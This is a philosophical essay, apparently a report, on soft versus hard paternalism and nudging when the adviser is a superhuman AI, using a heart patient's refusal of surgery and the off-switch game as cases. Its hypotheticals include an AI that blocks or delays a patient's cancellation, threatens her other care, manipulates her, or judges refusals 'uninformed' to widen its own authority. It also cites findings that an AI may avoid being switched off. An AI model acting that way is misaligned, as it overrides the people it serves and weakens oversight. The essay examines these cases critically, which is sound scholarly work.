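# Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and nudging when the paternalist is a superhuman AI

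## What separates soft from hard paternalism, and a nudge from coercion?

Paternalism means interfering with a person, or steering them, for their own good when they haven't asked for it. Governments do this when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension. Private individuals do it too. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* include a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife and doctors who do not tell patients the truth about their condition.

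An AI system can also play this part. When someone asks one about a treatment or a loan, it chooses the order, wording and emphasis of its answer, and its designers may have built it to make those choices with that person's welfare in view. A superhuman AI, meaning here a system well beyond the best humans in knowledge, prediction of people and persuasion, would have advantages in this role that no human adviser has had. Philosophers and economists already have two distinctions for judging paternalists. One is whether the person's choice is informed and really their own. The other is whether the paternalist's means leave every option open. Writers often confuse the two, partly because they use the word "soft" in both.

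An act is not paternalistic if the person affected has consented to it. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, gives the examples of hiring a professional to manage one's finances and of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Similarly, a person who tells an AI system to argue with her if she ever tries to stop her treatment has consented to that argument in advance, whereas only asking it for the survival figures does not give such consent.

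### The man at the bridge

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that a public officer or any passer-by may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

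When there is time to warn the man and harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought that only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing the bridge is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, or delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill treated the sale of poisons in the same way. He argued that making sellers label the bottle leaves buyers free, since no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, however, would make poisons expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

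The officer could restrain the man in exactly the same way before and after warning him. Restraint before the warning protects the man from a danger he doesn't know about, while restraint afterward protects him from his own judgment about what is worth risking and replaces it with the officer's.

Mill did not say outright what to do about a man who knows that the bridge will certainly collapse and walks on anyway. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that, for all the officer knows, the man wants to fall into the river. The officer was right to stop him the first time, because most people do not want that. On Feinberg's reading of Mill, once the man has heard the full warning and still wishes to proceed, the decision is his alone. Others hold that at least sometimes it is right to stop him even then.

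Mill and Feinberg gave different reasons for letting a person take a risk once he has been warned. Mill treated a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. Feinberg later argued from ownership. In a passage from *Harm to Self* (1986), quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he wrote that the life a rash person endangers belongs to that person and no one else, so he must be the one to decide, for better or worse. A superhuman adviser that predicted people's satisfaction more accurately than they do themselves would weaken Mill's reason, because its predictions would be better evidence than their choices. Feinberg's reason would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on who predicts better.

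### What makes a choice voluntary

Soft paternalism, in Feinberg's sense, is the view that others may interfere for a person's own good only when the person's choice is not substantially voluntary. It also allows a temporary intervention, like the officer's at the bridge, to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism is the view that others may override even an informed, voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. In this early essay, Feinberg called it "paternalism of the strong kind" and thought it had "an acrid moral flavor".

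*Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law article on the definition of hard paternalism, describes soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial. Hard paternalism also has serious defenders. Arneson points out that the good at stake for a person can be enormous and the interference very slight, as with seat belts, and he calls it fanaticism to ban such interference absolutely.

On Feinberg's account, a choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and contingencies and acts free of any coercive pressure or compulsion. Ignorance is the most obvious reason a choice falls short of this. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic. The relevant facts are those that would change the person's choice, judged by his or her own aims. A choice is also less than fully voluntary if the chooser is a small child or an adult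 whose reasoning is defective, or acts under an outside threat or a neurotic compulsion. Drink or great excitement can also temporarily cloud the judgment of someone who would choose differently the next morning. Grill's list of what voluntariness depends on also includes freedom from manipulation, which matters a great deal when the adviser is a very persuasive machine.

All of these come in degrees, and most choices fall somewhere in the middle. People disagree about how voluntary a choice must be to count as voluntary enough, and Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, concludes that the line between hard and soft is surprisingly difficult to draw satisfactorily.

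A foolish choice can still be voluntary. Feinberg imagined a Dr Doe who refuses to prescribe a drug to a Mr Roe because it will harm him. In one version, Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless. The state may stop him from taking it, because he would not be doing what he thinks he is doing. In another, Roe wants to be harmed. This is so strange that others may presume something is wrong with him, but if an impartial panel finds no illness or severe depression, the state must let him go ahead. In the last version, which Feinberg found the most troublesome, Roe accepts the risk for the sake of the pleasure. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria and then a violent death, there is a strong presumption that his choice is not voluntary. If it works more like tobacco, with a grave risk after twenty or thirty years, the risk may be unreasonable, but many normal people knowingly take it, and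 the state should not forbid him to take the drug.

For Feinberg, the purpose of any inquiry is to settle whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. Grill warns that someone who continues to class an act as involuntary only because its results are bad, without examining the agent's state of mind, is imposing his own standards of reasonableness on the agent.

Feinberg also held that judging a risk means considering how probable and how serious the harm is, how likely the risky course is to achieve its goal, how much that goal is worth to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. His example was a patient with heart disease who keeps working hard at his career, hoping to achieve something important, when he would probably live longer if he led a quiet life. Feinberg did not think the quiet life was necessarily the more reasonable choice. An outside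 expert can know far more than the patient about the probabilities and the alternatives, but risks are still hard for an outsider to judge because they also depend on what the goal is worth to the patient, which Feinberg called "the intimately personal factor".

On Feinberg's view, later regret does not make a choice non-voluntary, because voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice when it is made. Arneson describes young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. A soft paternalist cannot forbid them to smoke for the sake of their older selves, and this would also be true of an AI system that could predict the year in which they would come to regret it.

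### Nudges, defaults and coercion

The second distinction, between ways of intervening, owes its current form to the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They start from choice architecture, which is the way someone arranges and presents options, including the order, the wording and what happens if the chooser does nothing. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) call anyone who organises the context of a decision a choice architect. One of their examples is a doctor who has to describe alternative treatments to a patient, and an AI system that describes them is doing the same job.

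A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. It must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

Pensions are the best-known case. American employers used to ask workers whether they wanted to join the company's retirement plan, and those who did nothing stayed out. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes how several employers reversed this default by enrolling everyone automatically and letting workers opt out. Nobody lost an option, but enrolment rose dramatically. Sunstein and Thaler concluded that many workers have no settled preference about saving that a default could respect or violate. They added that some default has to exist, since a worker who does nothing must end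 up either in the plan or out of it.

Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism steers people toward what they would judge better for themselves and leaves them free to opt out. Not everyone calls this paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, which a warning label on a cigarette packet does not. By that standard, "benevolence" would be a better word for many nudges. Grill takes much the same view. A broader definition that also covers steering is more useful for AI, because most of what an AI adviser can do to a person is steer them.

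Coercion means removing options, or attaching penalties to them, so that the person cannot reasonably choose otherwise. Locked doors and prison sentences are examples. Some small penalties fall between nudges and coercion. Mill thought that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differed only in degree from prohibiting it, because the tax is a prohibition for anyone who cannot pay the higher price. Thaler and Sunstein grant that putting sweets in an obscure corner means choosing them takes slightly more mental effort, and that such a measure remains a nudge only while the added effort is small.

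Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving relevant reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Mill allowed any amount of it. The boundary between persuasion and nudging is still unclear, because somebody has to decide which facts to give. Sunstein (2013) observes in *The Storrs Lectures* that a government that requires a label about a car's fuel economy, but none about its acceleration, directs buyers' attention and to that extent steers them. He adds, in what he calls "a little science fiction", that a government would not be paternalistic at all if it had direct access to all of a person's concerns and gave accurate information about every one of them. A well-informed AI assistant comes closer to this than any label could, at least if it reports everything that matters to the person and does so evenly.

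Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

### Two meanings of "soft"

Feinberg and Sunstein define soft and hard paternalism differently, which can mislead readers of both. For Feinberg, the distinction depends on whether the person is choosing voluntarily. For Sunstein, it depends on the costs that the intervention imposes on choosers. Hard paternalism imposes large costs and soft paternalism imposes small ones or none, with a continuum in between. When Sunstein wants a sharp line, he draws it at material costs such as fines. He also uses "soft paternalism" and "nudge" interchangeably. This report calls Feinberg's criterion the voluntariness test and Sunstein's the cost test.

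The two tests can give opposite results. Seizing the man at the bridge is soft by the voluntariness test, because he does not know about the danger, but hard by the cost test, because physical force is a heavy imposition. Sunstein's own example of hard paternalism is a satellite navigation device that forces the car to follow the best route. This is hard by the cost test, even though the driver chose the destination. By the voluntariness test, it may be soft if the driver does not know that the bridge ahead is down, but it is hard if he knowingly takes a longer road because he likes the scenery.

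Mandatory waiting periods, which some American states impose on gun purchases, can be hard to classify as soft or hard paternalism. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann 2026) notes that they leave every option open and are less of a burden than a ban, so they count as soft under the cost test. The voluntariness test does not settle the matter, because the delay applies equally to people who have already thought the decision through.

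In a survey experiment with the general population in the United States, Grossmann tested whether paternalists rely less on a harsh tool when they also have a gentle one. Respondents set rules for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes worth $20 each, one of which would wipe out all the winnings. Every respondent could cap the number of boxes, and some could also make the stranger wait a day before deciding. Those who could impose the wait set the same cap as those who could not, and used the delay as an extra restriction. A game about money is quite different from medicine or law, but the result does not support the idea that nudges crowd out bans.

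The cost test measures what a person would lose by refusing, not how likely they are to refuse. Sunstein acknowledges that an approach that imposes no high material costs can still have a major effect on what people do. This limitation matters more for AI, because a conversation with a highly persuasive system might determine what the user does without imposing any cost on them.

### One patient, four cases

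The distinction between soft and hard paternalism concerns the chooser, and the one between nudging and coercion concerns the means, so they combine in four ways. One case can illustrate all four. A patient with a heart condition is about to refuse an operation her doctors recommend. Before she replies to the hospital, she discusses the decision with an AI that the hospital has connected to its booking system.

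In one version of the story, she believes that half of all patients die during the operation, when in fact 90 in 100 are alive five years later. The true figure would change her mind. In the other version, she knows the figures and has thought about them calmly. She would rather spend the coming months finishing her work than recovering, even if that choice shortens her life.

| | Nudge | Coercion |
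|---|---|---|
| **Non-voluntary choice:** she has the survival figure wrong | The system opens with the correct figure and shows a reply form with "keep my appointment" already ticked. She can change it with one tap. *Soft by both tests.* | The system holds back her cancellation until she has seen the correct figure. *Soft by the voluntariness test, hard by the cost test if the delay costs her much.* |
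| **Voluntary choice:** she knows the figures and prefers to refuse | The system shows the same opening and the same ticked form. *Soft by the cost test. By the voluntariness test it has no soft justification, if a nudge counts as interference.* | The system will not cancel the operation at all, or threatens to end her other care if she refuses. *Hard by both tests.* |

Where she is misinformed and the system only nudges, hardly anyone would object to its giving her the correct figure, which removes her mistake. The ticked box steers her towards keeping the appointment but leaves her as misinformed as before. If she keeps it out of inertia, her consent is no better informed than her refusal was. The wording of the figure can also sway her. People are far more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10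 per cent are dead, and Sunstein and Thaler note that doctors are prone to the same effect. A system could give both versions, but it would still have to put one first.

Holding back the misinformed patient's cancellation is like the bridge case. A soft paternalist can allow it only long enough to tell her the figure and check that she has understood. After that, her case belongs in the bottom row, and a system that still won't pass on her refusal is practising hard paternalism. Arneson's argument from enormous benefits and slight interference would be hard to apply here, because pressing heart surgery on someone is not a slight interference.

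The nudge aimed at the informed patient is the most contested of the four. Feinberg largely accepted mild pressure on people who know what they are doing. He wanted the state to confront smokers continually with the medical facts, and thought it might even use taxes and persuasion to make smoking less attractive, so long as it did not forbid it. A smoker can read a poster and still smoke, but the AI system in the hospital can adapt every sentence to the patient, and a superhuman one could predict which consideration would move her. If almost every patient in her position agreed to the operation, the option to refuse on the form would be weak evidence that the decision had been hers.

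The screen in the left-hand column is identical in both rows. Whether the system is correcting a mistake or trying to change a considered refusal depends entirely on what the patient believes and why she is refusing, so a system that has not found this out cannot know which kind of paternalism it is practising. Often it could ask her. The right-hand column requires power over her options, which this system has only because the hospital connected it to the bookings. An ordinary chatbot without that connection could use only words, so almost all the danger from that kind of adviser is in the left-hand column.

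The two distinctions interact here. If freedom from manipulation is part of what makes a choice voluntary, as Grill holds, then a nudge that manipulated the informed patient would turn her voluntary refusal into non-voluntary consent, even though every option stayed open to her. Could a system far more persuasive than any doctor nudge her without manipulating her? Soft paternalism also might not stay soft when the paternalist is superhuman, because such a system would nearly always know something about the operation that she does not, and ignorance of a material fact is what allows a soft paternalist to step in.

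## How uninformed must a choice be before an AI that knows far more may step in?

Soft paternalists let others interfere with a dangerous choice if the person is making it in ignorance. A superhuman AI would nearly always know something about the choice that the person doesn't. Someone who accepts both claims may end up allowing everything a hard paternalist allows, without having changed any of their principles. This is the expansion argument, and it has four steps:

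1. Soft paternalism permits interference, for a person's own good, with a choice she makes in ignorance.
2. Next to a superhuman AI, people make every choice in ignorance.
3. So soft paternalism permits a superhuman AI to interfere with any choice that may harm the person making it.
4. Hard paternalism permits more than this only when a choice is informed. If no choice is ever informed, the soft view and the hard view permit the same things.

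None of these steps requires the AI to be a better judge of what is worth doing. A company could sincerely reject hard paternalism, build an adviser on soft paternalist principles, and still end up with one that overrides people whenever it expects them to come to harm.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg raised a similar worry about his own early work. He had borrowed Aristotle's idea of a deliberate choice, which takes time, information, a clear head and highly developed powers of reasoning. He later found this test far too demanding. So few acts would pass it that others could interfere very often, and soft paternalism "would differ little in its application from hard paternalism". He also listed every factor that anyone counts against voluntariness, from rage and headaches to ignorance of the likely consequences of each alternative, and doubted that readers could remember making many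 choices free of them all.

A soft paternalist therefore needs a definition of "informed" that human beings can sometimes meet.

### Everything the AI knows

If being informed means knowing everything relevant that the AI knows, the expansion argument succeeds. But this is a poor definition even without an AI. Feinberg pointed out that if every false belief about an act's consequences counted against its voluntariness, all losing bets would be non-voluntary. Whether someone had gambled voluntarily would then depend on whether they won.

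The definition also makes voluntariness depend on how much the AI knows. Suppose a heart patient gives an informed refusal on Monday, and on Tuesday the hospital replaces its AI with a much better one. By this definition she is now uninformed, although she has forgotten nothing and her reasons are the same. But replacing the AI doesn't affect whether the refusal is her own.

A soft paternalist who stops someone to inform her must let her go once she is informed. If that required her to know everything a superhuman AI knows, she would never be informed enough, and the AI would always be permitted to interfere.

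### Facts that would change her mind

Aristotle distinguished acting in ignorance from acting by reason of ignorance, and Feinberg relied on the distinction. Someone acts by reason of ignorance only if knowing the truth would have changed what they did. A patient deciding whether to have surgery may not know who made the surgeon's gloves or how the anaesthetic acts on her nerve cells, but neither fact would change her decision, whereas the survival rate might. By this standard, a person is informed if she knows the material facts, meaning those that would change her choice given her own aims.

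So people do not always choose in ignorance. The patient who wants to finish her work might listen to the AI for a week and still refuse. The AI may know many things that she doesn't, but it has no soft paternalist reason to interfere unless those things bear on what she is trying to do.

A superhuman AI would still find many more material facts than a human adviser could, partly because it could predict more. A woman who bets her savings on a horse at 5 to 1 knows the odds, and if nobody knows the result, she takes the risk voluntarily. If an AI could reliably predict that the horse would lose, it would have a fact that would change her mind. Starting a business or getting married would also be less like a gamble and more like crossing the unsafe bridge, to the extent that an AI could predict the outcome.

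Small facts can also be material when a decision is close. If the patient is almost evenly torn, a detail about the ward might tip her towards refusing and a detail about physiotherapy might tip her back. The AI could call her uninformed for lacking either one. The benchmark makes sense only if it is based on what she would choose once she had taken in everything that bears on her aims. An AI that told her only the facts favouring one option would be steering her, even if all of them were true.

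Arneson objected that Feinberg's account seemed to make a choice non-voluntary whenever someone misjudged how best to reach his goals or temporarily lost sight of his most important values. Feinberg answered by separating mistakes of fact from mistakes about values. Taking arsenic for salt is a mistake of fact. But if a man simply has trouble deciding what matters to him, the choice he arrives at is his own, even if unwise. An AI might infer from the patient's history that she cares more about her grandchildren than her work. That would be a good reason to mention her grandchildren, but she would not be uninformed if she then put her work first.

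An AI might predict that a patient will regret refusing treatment, but later regret doesn't make her refusal non-voluntary. Still, the fact that, say, four in five similar patients regret refusing is material if hearing it would change her mind, so the AI may tell her. If she hears the forecast and still refuses, she has made an informed choice.

### A standard that rises with the stakes

Feinberg concluded that the graver and more probable the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be. A bystander who sees a very drunk man about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he believes is warm might warn him but has no reason to hold him back. If the man is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, someone must question him carefully before he jumps. Feinberg would accept a lower standard when the chance of serious injury is about 20 per cent than when it is about 50 per cent. The standard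 also rises when the harm is irrevocable, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether a person really chose to die.

He would not raise the standard just because the goal seems worth less than the risk, since that would bring in the outsider's judgment of what is worthwhile. But if the person doesn't know about a safer way to reach the same goal, the choice is less voluntary than it looked. If they learn about the safer way and still prefer the dangerous one, the soft paternalist has to let them take it.

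By this standard, the hospital's AI could move the patient's appointment from morning to afternoon just because she asked, but it should take much more care before accepting a refusal that may kill her. The sliding standard would stop an AI from interfering in most of daily life, but would let it interfere in the decisions people care about most, such as surgery, dangerous work and how to die. An AI that could predict further ahead would also find grave or irreversible consequences in more choices, so ones that now look minor would face the stricter test.

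Feinberg also allowed people to step in when an act is of a kind that hardly anyone chooses voluntarily. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force and find out what is going on. Feinberg thought the presumption that an act is involuntary was reliable in only a few cases, mainly familiar mistakes and some symptoms of psychosis. He added that an act's rarity justifies checking more carefully whether it is voluntary, but doesn't justify a higher standard of voluntariness. A superhuman AI might have statistics on almost every kind of choice and could flag anything that only one in a hundred similar people would do. Each check might count as soft paternalism, but eccentric people would have to explain themselves far more often than everyone else.

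The expansion argument still fails under the sliding standard, provided the standard stops at a level people can reach. Feinberg's example was a man who wants to take heroin. If the man believes he can stay on a small, steady dose, he doesn't know what he is risking. Even if he knows the facts, he may have only "a dim cognitive awareness" of them, and Feinberg suggested that the man might talk to advanced addicts. If he has fully taken in the danger and still wants the drug, his choice is voluntary.

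The law professor Thaddeus Pope argues in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005) that Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are in fact hard paternalism. Pope thinks this is the only reason Feinberg seems able to justify every reasonable restriction on soft grounds, and so to call hard paternalism superfluous. He wants lawmakers who rely on hard paternalism to say so openly, so that others can criticise it.

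His charge is most convincing against the demand for emotional appreciation. Anyone can check whether the patient knows the survival figure by asking her. It is much harder to establish that she has taken it to heart, and people who want to stop her can keep denying that she has. But Feinberg did not always stretch the soft view. He refused to defend compulsory motorcycle helmets on soft grounds, and proposed instead a safety course with films of collisions and a simple written exam, after which riders who still went without a helmet would be choosing to. Pope needs some notion of understanding too, since *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* lists decisions that are "not adequately understood" among the grounds for soft interference.

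Hanna found problems with every way of drawing the line that he examined, including one about people who are responsible for their own ignorance. Suppose the patient throws away the hospital's leaflet unread. If her choice is protected because the ignorance is her own fault, soft paternalists must abandon many badly misinformed people. If it is not protected, they may interfere with people who had every chance to find out and didn't take it. Hanna argued that soft paternalists will be unhappy with both answers. A superhuman adviser on every phone would make the dilemma worse, because almost anyone who was ignorant could have asked it. The AI could then step in hardly anywhere if such choices are protected, and nearly everywhere if they are not.

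### Why hard paternalists would drop the test

The philosopher Sarah Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, concludes from such difficulties that no line separates informed choices from uninformed ones. Some people would call a motorcyclist informed once he has read the accident figures, others only when he can vividly imagine life after a head injury. Most people, she says, "sort of know" the relevant facts most of the time. Because being informed is a matter of degree, she thinks we must use cost-benefit analysis to decide when interference is acceptable, and include the psychological burden on the people affected. On this basis, she would ban cigarettes.

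Arneson thinks that soft paternalists value voluntary choice too highly. Luck can give someone a wonderful life without careful choices, or make a series of highly voluntary choices all end in disaster. He imagines a young man who wants to kill himself out of disappointment because he has lost a romantic partner, or perhaps just a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. The man is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he would get over it. On Feinberg's view, he has a right to go ahead, and it seems that nobody may stop him by force. Arneson feels that something has gone wrong here, and most people would probably agree. A soft paternalist could reply that no such person would really be choosing voluntarily, but Arneson credits Feinberg with not making that reply.

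Arneson also argues from fairness. People who are good at choosing gain little from paternalistic laws, while those who are bad at it tend to be worse off already and could gain a lot. Opposition to paternalism therefore looks to him like "an ideology of the good choosers". Compared with a superhuman AI, everyone would be a bad chooser, so nearly everyone could gain from its interference. But Arneson also counts autonomy as a key part of a good life and says that a life spent being ordered about is not a good one. A seat-belt law requires one small concession, whereas an AI might have good grounds to require a hundred a day. A hard paternalist who agreed with Arneson would have to consider their combined effect on autonomy.

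Conly answers the fear of tyranny by arguing that all humans share the same weaknesses in reasoning, so these weaknesses cannot entitle one group to rule another. This argument would not carry over to AI either, because a superhuman AI might not share those weaknesses. Her only remaining safeguard would be that an elected government makes the paternalistic laws.

### A calculation with no place for consent

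*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a related question with a simple mathematical model. In the model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it has good reason to leave the decision to them when they are rational, but that reason weakens as they make more mistakes.

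A simplified version shows why. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the person with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and she judges it correctly with probability *r*, whether it is good or bad. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1). If it stops, the value is 0.

If the AI defers to her, the plan goes ahead either when it is good and she approves it, which has probability *pr*, or when it is bad and she approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The expected value is 10*pr* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to 10(*p* + *r* − 1).

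| AI's confidence in the plan (*p*) | Person's accuracy (*r*) | Act | Defer | Stop | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Act |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Act |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −8 | −1 | 0 | Stop |

Acting is worth 10(*p* − *r*) more than deferring. So if the person is right more than half the time, the AI acts without asking when *p* exceeds *r* and drops the plan without asking when *p* is below 1 − *r*. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, it consults her whenever its confidence is between 0.2 and 0.8. If she is right only 55 per cent of the time, as she might be on a question far beyond her, that range shrinks to 0.45–0.55.

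*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows their literal orders. But the robot performs worse if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and the paper suggested that it should err on the side of obedience. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) found that when an AI has information the person lacks, the best policy sometimes has the AI avoid being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational.

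The simple calculation gives no separate weight to whether a choice is voluntary. Suppose two patients are about to refuse an operation, with *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.7 for each. One has the wrong survival figure. The other knows every material fact, but the AI has found that people who reason as she does are dissatisfied with the result three times in ten. Acting scores 8 and deferring scores 6 in both cases, so the AI goes ahead with both operations. The calculation counts a person's choice only as evidence of what will turn out well for her, which was Mill's reason for respecting it, and leaves out Feinberg's reason, that it is her life.

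A designer could add a penalty, *v*, for overriding a voluntary choice. The AI would then act without asking only if 10(*p* − *r*) were greater than *v*. With *v* at 3 and *r* at 0.8, no level of confidence would be enough. With *r* at 0.6, the AI would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. But if the stakes were ten times as high, it could override her once *p* exceeded *r* by just 0.03. Only an infinite penalty would protect voluntary choices whatever the stakes, which was Feinberg's position in *Harm to Self*. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, points out that Feinberg retreated from it two years later, conceding that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, however slight, and that liberals differ in how large a "surcharge" they place on the reasons that can outweigh liberty.

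The usual welfare argument for banning paternalism without such a penalty is that paternalists know too little. Officials do not know citizens well, and laws are too blunt to fit individuals. Coons and Weber, in their introduction to the collection *Paternalism: Theory and Practice*, doubt that this is people's real objection. If it were, opponents of paternalism would be hoping for a breakthrough that made it work. A superhuman AI that knew each person intimately might be that breakthrough, and anyone who still objected must have a reason besides the paternalist's ignorance.

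The +10 and −10 also rest on the moral assumption that every part of a person's life can be measured in the same units and traded off against the others, as London and Heidari (2023) note of such scales in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They propose judging AI assistance by whether it helps people advance their own life plans, and they count unjustified paternalism as one way it can fail. In the patient's case, somebody has to decide how many points an unfinished book is worth against two more years of life before the formula can be applied.

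### Telling her first

The calculation treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but an AI can usually raise it by telling her what she doesn't know. If *p* is 0.9 and the patient's *r* is 0.6 because she has the wrong survival figure, acting scores 8 and deferring scores 5. If learning the correct figure raises her accuracy to 0.95, deferring scores 8.5 and becomes the better option. If she just took the AI's word and approved the plan, the score would be 8, the same as if the AI had acted alone. She can do better than that if she knows something about herself that the AI has missed.

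This is the main reply to the expansion argument. For a soft paternalist, the patient's ignorance was the only reason to interfere, and that reason disappears once she knows. An AI that knew far more than she did would probably also be far better at explaining it. It could put the figures in her own language, answer questions at any hour and check that she had understood. If one sentence would have informed her, soft paternalism doesn't justify blocking her cancellation without saying it. So soft paternalism permits much less interference than the expansion argument suggests, and usually only for as long as it takes to explain the facts to her.

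Hard paternalists can accept most of this. Conly agrees that informing people would ideally be the best way to save them from their mistakes, but she turns to coercion because she thinks informing them often doesn't work. Pope sets seven conditions for justified hard paternalism, including strong evidence, a significant harm and a high chance of success. Another is that no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, is available. Under that condition, an AI that could have solved the problem by talking would not be allowed to use force.

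Garber and colleagues found that in their game, more communication never makes the expected result worse, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often. So an AI that has told the patient one thing out of fifty may have no more reason to leave the decision to her than before.

When there is no time, a car's AI may have to brake before it can explain why, just as the officer in Mill's example may have to grab a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. The restraint should then last only until the person can hear the reason. But a superhuman AI would often see the danger coming. If it worked out an hour ago that a patient was about to stop taking a vital medicine, and said nothing until she went to throw it away, it created the emergency itself. A soft paternalist should not accept the lack of time as a reason for it to step in.

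Conly argues that prescription laws exist because medicine is complicated and many people could not really understand the facts even if they read up on them. An AI's knowledge of drugs or markets might be as far beyond doctors as medicine is beyond their patients. But a patient who cannot follow the model that produced a survival figure may still understand what it means for 90 people in 100 to be alive after five years. A fact that is material by her own aims must affect something she cares about, so the AI can usually describe that effect to her. Often, though, she cannot check that the description is true, and then it can inform her choice only if she believes the AI.

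Feinberg and Conly largely agree that a paternalist may step in when someone does not believe a warning, which favours the AI. Conly describes a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refuses to believe her warning, she will pull his arm away from his mouth. Feinberg imagined a pedestrian who reads a sign saying that a bridge is unsafe, calls it a lie and walks on. He is being perverse, but he has not chosen to fall onto the rocks, so the police may hold him back. The young Arneson, who opposed paternalism more strictly than Feinberg did, thought that once the man had read a clear sign, he was entitled to make his own mistake.

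However, Feinberg limited his answer to dangers known with near certainty. He also described a Dr Brink, a brilliant scientist who has spent ten years building a pair of wings. Most of his colleagues think his experiments are flawed, but nobody knows for sure whether the wings will work. Feinberg thought Brink had a right to test them and take the consequences.

It seems more reasonable to treat a superhuman AI's warning like the opinion of Brink's colleagues than like the arsenic. The AI might be almost certain, but the patient can't see inside it, and there may be no human expert who can confirm what it says. If she doubts the warning, she isn't ignoring clear evidence, because she doesn't have any. The AI's private confidence would not be enough until people could check its warnings in some other way, for example against a public record of how often similar ones have proved right. Under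 this rule, some people would die after refusing to believe warnings that were true. If the record showed that thousands of such warnings had been right and almost none wrong, the patient's position would be much closer to the pedestrian's.

### Who decides that she has understood?

Everything so far assumes that someone can tell when a person is informed. In practice, the AI might make that judgment, and so decide whether it may interfere. It could reason that anyone who understood the figures would accept the operation, so a patient who has not accepted it does not understand them. She could prove the AI wrong only by agreeing to the operation. Feinberg warned against the same circular reasoning in psychiatry, where a strange choice can be taken as proof of an illness, and the illness as proof that the choice was not voluntary. He required independent evidence of the illness.

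Even without malice, an AI can have an incentive to class choices as uninformed. If a hospital scores its AI by how many patients survive, the AI's score improves each time it classes a refusal as uninformed and persuades the patient to reconsider. Cohen, reviewing Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest* (2018), describes the liberal complaint that paternalism hands power over people's choices to those who seldom deserve it and often abuse it. An AI might be more competent than any official, but the complaint would still apply if the AI could extend its own authority by judging people to be confused.

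Feinberg would let the policeman stop the man with the axe but would have a tribunal decide whether the man was acting voluntarily. The tribunal would investigate the facts without making him prove that he was sane, and its standards of evidence would be stricter for graver harms.

A hospital could not convene a tribunal for every refusal, but it could adapt Feinberg's exam for motorcyclists. Its doctors might write a few questions in advance about the survival figure, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. A patient who answered them correctly would count as informed whatever she then decided, and the AI would have to relay her refusal. Conly would object that someone can pass such a test and still only "sort of know". That may be true, but a hospital that wanted deeper understanding would need evidence of it other than the patient's agreement to the operation.

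## Can an AI steer people toward what they themselves would want?

An AI that can hold back a patient's decision has to be right about whether she understands it. Libertarian paternalists would only let the AI arrange her options so that she tends to choose the one she would judge best for herself, while leaving her free to choose another. The AI could then act on an uncertain guess about what she knows and wants, since she could correct a wrong guess by choosing differently.

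Sunstein has worked this idea out in the most detail. He introduced it in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), expanded it in *Brave New World?* (2024), and defended it as a form of liberalism in *Liberal AI* (2026). A choice engine is an AI system that recommends or arranges options to make up for a person's missing information and biases. An ordinary chatbot can serve as a simple one. In 2024, Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. It listed eight breeds, starting with golden retrievers. Sunstein, who knows a lot about dogs, thought the answer was excellent, although he likes Labradors best. Someone who knew nothing about dogs would have found the list much harder to judge.

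### What a choice engine would do

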